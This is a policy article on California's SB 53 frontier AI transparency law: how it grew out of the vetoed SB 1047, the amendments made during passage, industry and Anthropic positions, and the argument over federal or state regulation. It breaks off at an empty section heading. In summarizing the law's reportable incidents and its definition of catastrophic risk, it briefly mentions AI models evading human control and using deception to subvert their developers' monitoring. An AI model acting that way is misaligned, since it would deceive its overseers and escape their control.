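# California's SB 53 and the 2025 argument over federal or state regulation of frontier AI

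## From the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53: the report, the bill and the law

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who warn of dangers. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed Wiener's first attempt, a stricter bill called SB 1047.

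Opponents of both bills argued that rules for "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models, should come from Congress and federal agencies. Supporters answered that Congress had passed no such rules and that California, home to many of the leading companies, could not wait for it to act. In this debate, "preemption" means federal law displacing state law, or state law displacing local law. "Patchwork" is the opponents' word for many differing state laws that one company must obey at once.

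### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of 11 September that describes both bills, much of the burden would have fallen before training began, when a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the whole system down and reasonable measures against "critical harm". Before release, the developer would have had to assess what the model could do, and the bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether their customers meant to train such a model.

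| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Duties before training | Safety protocol, cybersecurity, reasonable measures against critical harm | None tied to the start of training |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; the developer publishes a report |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
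| Oversight body | New Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator; existing state offices share the work |
| Liability | For death, injury, property damage, theft or imminent risk to public safety that a model causes | For failing to publish or report, for false statements, and for breaking one's own framework |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat offenses; damages also possible | $1 million per violation |

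SB 1047 would have had officials and courts decide whether a company's precautions were reasonable, whereas SB 53 has the company write its own standard and lets the state punish it for departing from that standard or misdescribing it. SB 1047's maximum penalties would also have risen with the amount a developer spent on computing for a model, while SB 53's maximum is the same for a model of any size. A developer that spent $100 million on computing would have faced a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation of SB 1047 and up to $30 million for later ones.

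### The Working Group report

Newsom complained, among other things, that SB 1047 lacked a basis in evidence, and in September 2024 he asked three scholars to provide one: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads Berkeley's college of computing and data science. The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out on 17 June 2025. The Governor of California (2025) presented it as help towards "workable guardrails" for generative AI. The report took no position on any particular bill.

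The group's motto was "trust but verify". It argued that policy should draw on what developers know, since they know more about their models than anyone else, but that outsiders need a way to check it. It cited the tobacco and oil industries, whose internal research pointed to serious harm while their public statements stressed doubt. The group said it did not attribute the same motives to AI companies, but it did find them opaque. In a 2024 transparency index, major developers scored an average of 34% for training data, 31% for risk mitigations and 15% for the effects of models once in use.

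Bommasani and colleagues wanted companies to publish more about their safety and security practices and pre-release testing, but they did not think publication was enough. They argued that outside evaluators are more numerous and varied than any company's own staff and have no commercial stake in the results. Because developers' terms of service often forbid research that would expose flaws, the group favored a legal safe harbor for independent researchers.

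The group modeled its proposal for incident reporting on existing systems for aircraft, medicines and cyberattacks. It advised combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and starting with a narrow list of reportable harms because a broad one can make important reports hard to find among trivial ones.

Its advice on thresholds, which determine the companies a law covers, caused more trouble later. A legislator can base a threshold on the developer's size, the model's cost, the model's measured abilities or its effect on the public. The group cautioned against generic measures of company size. Small firms can build powerful models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, and a size test can also cover big companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The group considered training compute, the number of operations used to train a model,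 a usable first filter but a poor test on its own.

On the question of federal or state regulation, Bommasani and colleagues wrote in the report that states "can pioneer novel policies while working toward harmonization across jurisdictions". They accepted that a patchwork of rules imposes costs, and proposed that California align its rules with those of other governments. They also supported leaving room for federal action if it protected consumers to a comparable degree, because weaker federal regulation of tobacco had preempted more assertive state efforts. Their position differs from the view that states should wait for Congress to act.

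### How the bill changed on its way through the Legislature

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and the Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May, according to the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). That vote is little evidence of support for the eventual law, because the May version dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The disclosure duties were added in July, after the Working Group had finished.

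The July bill followed the report closely. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier analysis, *SB 53* (2025), dated 16 July, describes amendments that added annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Developers would also have had to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but they would not have had to maintain that ability. The committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller startups.

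Then came the narrowing. The record shows amendments on 2 and 5 September, and the committee's September analysis lists together everything that had changed since its July vote, with the explanation that the changes were made "to address opposition concerns". Among them:

- The independent audits disappeared.
- The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million, and models below the compute threshold dropped out.
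- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology instead sends the Legislature recommendations each year.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.
- Assessments of risk from a company's internal use of its models moved from public disclosure to confidential summaries for the state.
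- Some categories of reportable incident shrank to events that actually cause harm.
- The ban on false or misleading statements gained an exception for statements that are reasonable and in good faith.
- The detailed safety framework became a duty for large developers only, with simpler disclosures and a shorter report for the rest.
- "Catastrophic risk" absorbed the separate definition of dangerous capabilities, and new exemptions covered publicly available information, falls in share value and lawful federal activity.
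- A new clause preempted local regulation of frontier models.

The removal of the audits is the clearest departure from the Working Group's reasoning. The group had not prescribed this particular audit rule, and some who commented on its draft had warned that evaluators lacked agreed standards, but its motto called for verification. The law still requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but a company that barely uses them can comply by saying so.

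It is less clear whether the revenue threshold follows the report's advice. Trade associations opposing the bill quoted the report's caution against company-size tests, which is relevant because a small firm with a dangerous model escapes the heaviest duties. The caution is less relevant to large companies that do little AI work, such as a retailer, because SB 53 applies the revenue test only to companies that have already passed the compute test. The report also accepted that revenue could be a suitable threshold where the aim is to protect startups, which was the committee's stated aim in July.

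The Assembly passed the amended bill 59–7 on 12 September. The next day the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 29–8, according to the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). The bill went to Newsom on 23 September, six days before he signed it.

### What the law requires

The signed text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), sorts developers into two tiers. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained or begun training such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

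Most of the duties depend on what counts as a "catastrophic risk". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight. The definition does not cover bias, deepfakes or job losses.

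A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework covers ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous abilities, how it responds, and how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers adjusted in training). The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The law sets no minimum level of safety, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one.

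Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model or substantially modified version. Smaller developers give basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. Large developers must also send summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use of their models to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

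Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
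- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can trigger a report before harm occurs, and an incident in 2026 tested that limit.

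The law's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. They need not allege a crime, only a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This provision adopts a suggestion of the Working Group, which had pointed out that a company can act dangerously without breaking any statute. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees.

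Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and are capped at $1 million per violation. Some summaries of SB 53 still list $10 million, which was the cap before September. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones must report incidents but face no civil penalty if they don't.

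### The federal and local clauses

SB 53 partly addresses the patchwork complaint by letting the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident-reporting rules. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require reports to California. A developer that chooses the federal standard declares its intent to the office. The state then treats the developer as complying with California's rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard, an arrangement lawyers call deemed compliance.

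A developer that opts in and then falls short of the federal standard violates California law, even if the standard is only guidance that the federal government does not enforce. If the standard later weakens so that it no longer qualifies, the office must withdraw the designation. The clause covers only incident reporting, so the framework, the transparency reports and the whistleblower rules would continue to apply beside any federal counterpart. The office may designate a federal standard but is not required to.

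SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The law itself preempts any city or county rule adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, whether or not that rule is stricter. The Legislature thus gave companies a single set of rules within California, as they wanted Congress to do nationwide.

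## The case for leaving frontier AI rules to the federal government

The federal-primacy argument is that Congress or federal agencies, not the states, should set the rules for frontier AI. It is strongest on national security, because judging whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon requires knowing how such weapons work, and much of that knowledge is classified. Federal agencies employ people who have it, while the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53 is a disaster agency. Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent Newsom a letter on 11 August titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He wrote that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, could carry out testing "that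 a state simply cannot do".

Developers also tend to build one model for the whole country. If a separate version for each state costs too much, the strictest large state in effect regulates everyone, including people who have no vote there. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) warned in *Who Regulates AI* that a state such as California or Texas "could set the rules for the nation". Adam Thierer, in his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, added that AI systems become more useful as more people use them, and that fragmented state rules hinder this.

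Another argument for federal rules is that developers would otherwise have to comply with a patchwork of state laws. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared SB 53 with the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2025. New York's bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's gave them 15 days. Penalties in New York's bill ran to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats, compared with $1 million in California's. A company could meet both deadlines by working to the shorter one, so that difference would have added little cost. The burden grows if states contradict one another or each require their own audit. OpenAI (2025), in a public post about Lehane's letter, counted 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures that year, though few of them dealt with catastrophic risk.

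Opponents also cited competition with China. In a February 2025 Marketplace interview, *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI*, a16z's head of AI policy, Matt Perault, called the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a model a "Sputnik moment" and said that the United States could not compete under a state-by-state patchwork. Lehane wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would gain from rules that slowed their American rivals. This is partly an argument against regulation at any level, since a Chinese developer could ignore federal law too. But the federal government, unlike California, can restrict imports and exports.

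None of this explains what should happen while no federal rule exists. In 2024, the opponents of SB 1047 had an answer.

### The federal program behind the 2024 letters

On 8 May 2024 the software trade association SIIA (2024) joined nine other groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, in a letter against SB 1047. The groups wrote that the federal government was already dealing with the issue, and they could point to the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden had issued in October 2023. The order required companies to notify the government when they trained a model that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. They also had to share the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. The National Institute of Standards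 and Technology (NIST) was writing testing guidelines.

The coalition wanted NIST to finish its work first, after which California could consider safety protocols tied to NIST's standards. It also objected to overlap with the executive order, which had told federal agencies to work out how cloud companies should check their customers. SB 1047 would have imposed similar but different checks.

By August 2024, supporters of SB 1047 were arguing that Congress was too dysfunctional to wait for. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, a flyer urging legislators to vote no, replied that "the federal government IS acting" and cited draft guidance that NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute had released in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (22 August 2024) called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal work.

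These claims were accurate, but they described executive action. Congress had passed nothing comparable, and any later president could withdraw the order.

CalChamber repeated the argument in January 2025. Its *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) said Wiener had justified SB 1047 by pointing to Congress's failure to act on social media and data privacy, and called these comparisons "false equivalencies". It argued that AI safety was a global issue that warranted a federal solution, and that the federal government was "actively taking action". It again cited the Biden order, the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House and NIST's standards, but named no bill in Congress.

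President Donald Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, ending companies' duty under it to report their training runs and test results. The AI Safety Institute remained, and the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI that June. After the revocation, asking California to wait for the federal government meant asking it to wait for rules that did not yet exist or to rely on voluntary agreements.

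CalChamber did say in its paper that it was open to supporting some state action, namely voluntary commitments through a California executive order or bill, and "reasonable safety frameworks" that did not regulate models themselves. SB 53 came closer to this position than SB 1047 had, because it let companies write their own frameworks, although it made those frameworks binding.

### The same groups in 2025

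CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet took a softer position on SB 53 than on SB 1047. In the 2024 floor alert, the coalition had said that "no amount of fine-tuning" could repair SB 1047. In July 2025 the three groups' position on SB 53 was "oppose unless amended", and they told Wiener they expected amendments could resolve their concerns. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted their July letter at length. The groups repeated the 2024 objection that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger, so a bill aimed at large developers would miss risky models from small ones. Other objections were new or more precise. The groups compared publishing detailed cybersecurity practices to a bank posting its camera locations and guards' routines online. They objected to classing contractors as employees in the whistleblower rules, and suggested protecting both under a separate term,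 "covered person". They also wanted a test of intent for false statements, permission to use existing model cards as transparency reports, and 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty.

The groups got much of what they had asked for. The September amendments excused reasonable statements made in good faith and let a model card serve as the transparency report. They also removed protection for contractors altogether, which went further than the July letter had asked. The groups thanked Wiener for the improvements but kept their position of "oppose unless amended". In their September letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also excerpted, they still objected to the focus on large developers. They warned that hackers or foreign governments might obtain the risk summaries that companies would send to the state. They called a $1 million penalty excessive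 for what might be a paperwork error, and asked again for the 60 days.

In the quoted passages, the three groups did not argue that frontier AI should be left to the federal government. This does not prove that they dropped the argument once the Biden order was gone, because the committee left out the opening and the end of the September letter. In May 2024 the coalition had made its federal argument in the opening paragraph and again in a section towards the end, so any repeat of it would probably be in the omitted parts. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, a newsletter report from early September, also said that the bill's opponents were still complaining of a patchwork, mostly in Wiener's office and less in public.

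Opponents did put less emphasis on federal efforts in 2025. The 2024 coalition gave a whole section of its letter to them, while the long passages quoted in 2025 were about drafting. The loss of the federal program probably contributed to this change, as did the fact that SB 53 was a much milder bill, which gave its opponents less reason to try to defeat it and more to gain from negotiating. The July letter even suggested that SB 53 could anticipate "national or international benchmarks" for testing models, which assumes that a California law would work alongside federal standards.

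### Trade associations that wanted a national law

Other associations raised the federal question directly, though they gave it very different weight. The Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, wrote to Newsom on 12 August asking him to veto SB 53 and four other bills if they reached him in their current form. On SB 53, it said that such broad regulation of such a strategically important technology "should be a federal issue". It cited the New York bill as evidence that a patchwork of state rules was forming.

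The association did not say which federal law or agency should regulate frontier models. In the same letter, it opposed a bill on AI in healthcare and listed the federal health privacy law, an anti-discrimination provision and NIST's guidance as protections already in force. It offered no such list for frontier models. The letter therefore gives a reason for Congress to act, but little reason to think Californians were protected in the meantime.

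The Business Software Alliance (2025), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, was more accommodating. In a letter of 21 August to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, it said that "a single, national law" would be most effective, but accepted that states had led on consumer privacy and were leading again on AI. It devoted a few lines to this question and the remaining pages to the bill's contents, as they stood before the September amendments.

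The alliance wanted lawmakers to regulate risky uses of AI instead of models in general, since the same model might run part of a power grid or suggest a recipe. It warned that published safety protocols could give attackers a roadmap. It also said that auditors had no agreed standards to apply, and that companies would have to report to the state even when a clerical error briefly gave an employee access to model weights. The last two complaints were fair criticisms of the text at the time, and the September amendments largely answered them by removing the audit requirement and making unauthorized access reportable only if it led to death or injury. The changes gave companies that mainly feared these provisions less reason to oppose the final bill, but they didn't address the concerns of companies that objected to any state law on the subject.

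Chamber of Progress, another technology trade association, opposed the bill, but the passages of its letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in July do not rely on the federal argument. It called the definition of catastrophic risk vague, said companies would waste effort planning for speculative harms, and predicted that some AI development would leave California. It also criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, but the text before the committee counted computing operations instead, and the committee was adding a test of annual revenue. The Consumer Technology Association made a similar complaint about cost in August, which suggests that parts of both letters were written about an earlier draft or SB 1047.

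### OpenAI's request for deemed compliance

In his letter of 11 August, Lehane did not name SB 53, but he asked California to treat a developer as "compliant with its state requirements" once it had either signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. The Code sets out how makers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had already announced its intention to sign the Code and had committed to working with CAISI, so the company would have qualified almost immediately.

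When Lehane made his proposal, SB 53 would have required large developers to publish a safety protocol and transparency reports, notify the state of serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and, from 2030, hire outside auditors. Read literally, the proposal would have let a company satisfy all of these requirements with a CAISI agreement. But the CAISI work he described consists of evaluating models for abilities that matter to national security. That work is valuable, and a state would struggle to copy it, but it does not by itself give the public a safety framework to read or protect an employee who reports a danger. Lehane also did not say what would happen if a company broke its agreement or withdrew from it.

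The federal clause in the signed law is much narrower. It covers only incident reporting and accepts only federal standards at least as strict as the state's. The deemed compliance OpenAI wanted therefore appears in one part of the law, though OpenAI may not be the reason.

In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds argued that Lehane's proposal was presented as harmonization but was actually substitution, because it asked California to accept other frameworks in place of its own. Harmonization, in the writer's view, means aligning definitions and cutting duplicate paperwork while each government keeps the power to enforce its own law. The writer also noted that CAISI's findings may be classified and that California could not enforce CAISI's agreements. The EU Code is voluntary and treats much public disclosure as optional.

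The point about the EU Code is only partly right. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the Code is binding, so a signatory would still answer to European regulators. Those regulators would be enforcing European law, though, and California's Attorney General would have no role. The criticism of the CAISI route is stronger because no comparable federal statute backed those agreements.

nomadsvagabonds conceded part of Lehane's argument about the state's lack of expertise, agreeing that California should not be testing models against classified biological threats. But SB 53 did not require the state to do this, and a state needs no security clearance to require that a company publish its safety plan, report accidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The national security argument is therefore good evidence that the federal government should handle dangerous-capability testing,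 but weak evidence against SB 53. Like Anthropic, the developer that endorsed SB 53, the writer agreed with the large AI companies that one robust federal framework would be better than many state laws, but objected that no such framework existed.

Lehane also warned against a "CEQA" for AI, referring to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970. OpenAI blamed that law for making housing much harder to build. The comparison fits SB 53 poorly. CEQA requires agencies to study a project's effects before they approve it, and opponents can sue to stop the project. SB 53 has no approval step, and a developer may release a model as soon as it publishes the required report.

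Industry did not agree on what California should do instead. Lehane wanted smaller developers exempted from rules that large companies could better afford. CalChamber's coalition objected to leaving them out, arguing that small developers could also build dangerous models.

### Andreessen Horowitz and the Commerce Clause

Andreessen Horowitz added a constitutional argument to these policy arguments. The Commerce Clause of the U.S. Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have read into it an unwritten limit on the states. Lawyers call this limit the "dormant" Commerce Clause because it applies even when Congress has passed no law. The firm's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* explains that this limit may prevent states from significantly burdening interstate commerce.

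a16z's *The Evidence Gap* divides the doctrine into separate limits. A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states. It may not reach too far into conduct beyond its borders. And it may not burden interstate commerce in a way that is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. The firm accepted that discrimination is rare in state AI laws. It worried more about reach, and gave the example of one state's disclosure law burdening an open-source developer in another state who never meant to offer a product there.

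In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, a16z called the doctrine "a guidepost for effective AI governance" and did not claim that the Constitution bars states from regulating AI. It wanted states to act against harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination, but objected to state rules on how developers build models. SB 53 does not fit clearly into either category. It regulates developers, not users, but it prescribes no method of building a model and mostly requires developers to disclose their practices and follow them.

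The leading recent precedent, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), also came from California. The state had banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in confinement it considered cruel, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers argued that California was regulating farming across the country and that the law's burden outweighed any local benefit. They did not allege that it discriminated against out-of-state producers.

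All nine justices rejected the producers' argument that a state law is automatically invalid if it has large effects outside the state. The producers also lost, five to four, on their argument that the law's burdens outweighed its benefits, though the five justices in the majority did not agree on the reason. a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause Explained* acknowledges that the Court upheld the law, but describes the decision as so splintered that it left much confusion.

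Under *Ross*, a court could not strike down SB 53 merely because OpenAI or Google must adjust its practices nationwide to comply, which is the simplest version of the firm's argument. The claim of excessive burden also looks weak, because the heavier duties fall only on large developers and consist largely of writing, publishing and reporting. A challenger would have had a stronger case against SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement and a ban on some releases.

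A company with no business in California could still bring a narrower challenge to SB 53, and it would have a better case than the producers who challenged the state's pork law. That law applied to meat sold in California, so a farmer could avoid it by selling elsewhere. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by whether it trains a certain kind of model, and the definition doesn't say that the developer must train or sell the model in California. However, many of the leading developers have their headquarters in the state.

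Other writers tried to distinguish *Ross* because it did not concern AI. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI involves interstate commerce and speech far more than older technologies did, so some state AI laws may violate the dormant Commerce Clause or the First Amendment. The First Amendment objection may be the more serious one for a law that works by compelling companies to publish information. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) says that the doctrine limiting a state law's reach beyond its borders has no settled constitutional basis, and that almost any state's rule for digital products may affect other states.

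The trade associations wanted federal rules in place of state ones, but the constitutional argument would only remove state rules. If a court struck down SB 53 under the dormant Commerce Clause, no federal rules would replace it until Congress acted. Congress could also use its power to authorize state laws that the doctrine would otherwise forbid.

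## The case for California acting before Congress

Supporters of SB 53 mostly agreed with its opponents that one national law would be better than many state laws. In KQED's 2024 report *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*, Wiener said he would love to have "one unified, federal law" on AI safety, but that Congress had not come close to passing one. In May 2025, he and more than 30 other state legislators from both parties wrote to congressional leaders to oppose a ban on state AI rules. According to *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation*, a release from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, the legislators called a patchwork of state laws undesirable and supported federal regulation of high-risk AI, but wanted states to keep their powers until it came.

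Supporters of acting anyway also argue that no binding federal rules for frontier AI exist, that the risks may cause harm before Congress writes some, and that a state law can give way once it does. After Trump revoked the Biden order, opponents could hardly dispute the first claim, but they could still question how urgent the risks were and whether California would really defer to federal law.

Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in August 2024 that people might be able to seriously misuse AI in cyberattacks and biology in as little as one to three years. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Wiener's office, quoted the Working Group's finding that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown between its March draft and its final report in June. Neither statement shows that a catastrophe was close, and Anthropic sells the models whose power it was describing. But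 SB 53 requires some writing and reporting from large developers, so even a modest chance of serious harm before Congress acts could justify it. SB 1047 was much more demanding and therefore needed stronger evidence.

### Wiener and the sponsors

Wiener explained the origin of his bills in an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He told the legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein that AI lab employees and startup founders in San Francisco had worried that the public was relying on non-binding pledges. He said the companies' chief executives had promised safety testing to Congress, to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, then objected when he tried to write the promise into law.

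Wiener had little faith that Congress would act. California passed net neutrality and data privacy laws in 2018, and seven years later neither had a federal counterpart. He blamed Republicans for much of the inaction in 2025, but conceded that Congress had passed no significant technology regulation under Democrats either.

SB 53's three sponsors were the advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. Encode (2025) and more than 20 other organizations, many of them concerned with children's safety online, wrote to Newsom on 24 September that policymakers had failed to act when social media was new and should not repeat the mistake with AI. They argued that whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, could have come forward years earlier if the law had protected them.

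CalChamber had already rejected such comparisons. The history of social media is good evidence that Congress can go a long time without regulating a technology, but it has little bearing on whether AI will cause mass casualties. The comparison also fits SB 53 imperfectly, because the law covers catastrophes rather than the harms to teenagers that most concerned these groups. The law's whistleblower provisions usually wouldn't protect an employee who revealed that a chatbot was damaging young users' mental health.

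### Anthropic in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic did not support SB 1047 as Wiener first wrote it. In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) objected that the state could sue a company over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred and while nobody knew which precautions worked. Under its own proposal, companies would design and publish their safety plans, and the state could act if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. Anthropic called the core of its proposal a rule that a company would share legal liability for a catastrophe if its poor plan had contributed to it.

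The Legislature adopted some of these changes. On 21 August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. He still disliked the ambiguous rules for mandatory audits, the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, the short deadline for reporting incidents and the breadth of the whistleblower protections. He wrote that the federal government might in theory be the best body to handle national security risks, but he feared Congress would not act in time.

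Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without hedging on 8 September 2025, three days after the last major amendments. Anthropic (2025) again preferred federal rules to a patchwork, and again said that AI would keep advancing whether or not there was "consensus in Washington". Its view on federal regulation had barely changed in a year, so its position changed because the bill was different. SB 53 relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" that Anthropic thought had plagued SB 1047. The new bill also matched much of what the company had asked for in July 2024: published plans with no prescribed standard, no new regulator, 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, and no whistleblower rules for contractors.

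SB 53 did not contain the liability rule. Amodei had warned in August 2024 that transparency alone might let companies declare very weak safety practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". SB 53 is a little tougher than that, since the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer can still write a weak one. Anthropic did not mention liability in its endorsement.

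Anthropic did not ask for the audits to be restored, but it did ask for three other improvements. It called the threshold of 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point that might miss some powerful models. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to be able to update the rules. The September amendments had just changed the bill in the opposite direction on those last two points.

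Anthropic's main argument for a binding law was about competition. A developer that tests its models thoroughly and publishes unflattering results is at a disadvantage to a more secretive rival. Anthropic argued that as models grow more powerful, companies may face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to keep up. If the law requires every developer to disclose, none gains an advantage by withholding results. This is a sound argument against cutting programs secretly, but a weaker one against cutting them openly, which SB 53 allows.

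Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the bill. It already published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it tests models and adds safeguards as they become more capable, and "system cards" describing each model's abilities and limits. The law would therefore require little new work from it, while rivals that disclosed less would have to catch up. But Anthropic itself wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a right-leaning think tank, said in a report published by Times of San Diego that the largest developers believed their existing documents mostly met the law's requirements. Even so, Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the supporters that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed in September. It also gave up the freedom to abandon its voluntary policy without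 penalty, since the law requires companies to follow a framework.

### Newsom's veto and signing messages

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but he did not accept the argument of opponents who had asked him to leave frontier AI to Washington. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, but that it had to rest on evidence and science.

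Newsom objected to the bill's design. He said it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller ones proved just as dangerous, and did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He cited the federal AI Safety Institute's work on national security guidance, along with his own administration's studies of threats to California's infrastructure, as an example of evidence-based policy rather than a reason for the state to stay out.

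Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a release from his office, that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He had a point, since Newsom later signed SB 53, which also covers only models above a compute threshold, regardless of where people use them. SB 53's lighter duties and the backing of experts Newsom had chosen himself probably mattered more to him than the objection about size.

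Newsom's support for state action became firmer in the year between the two messages. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) said California could provide "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", especially while there were no national AI safety standards. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), released by his office the same day, blamed the federal government for failing to enact a sensible AI policy and presented SB 53 as filling the gap.

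He also said that if the federal government adopted standards that matched or exceeded SB 53's protections, the Legislature should align state law with them so that businesses would not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He did not call for alignment with weaker standards, and he told the Legislature to maintain SB 53's "high bar".

The promise to defer to federal rules is thus conditional, and SB 53 provides for this only in incident reporting. For everything else, legislators would have to pass another bill, and a signing message cannot oblige them to. Congress's power to preempt state law better protects companies worried about overlapping rules, because it doesn't depend on California's consent. But Congress could also use that power to impose a weaker standard. Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein that he feared a "watered-down" federal law combined with preemption.

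### California's members of Congress

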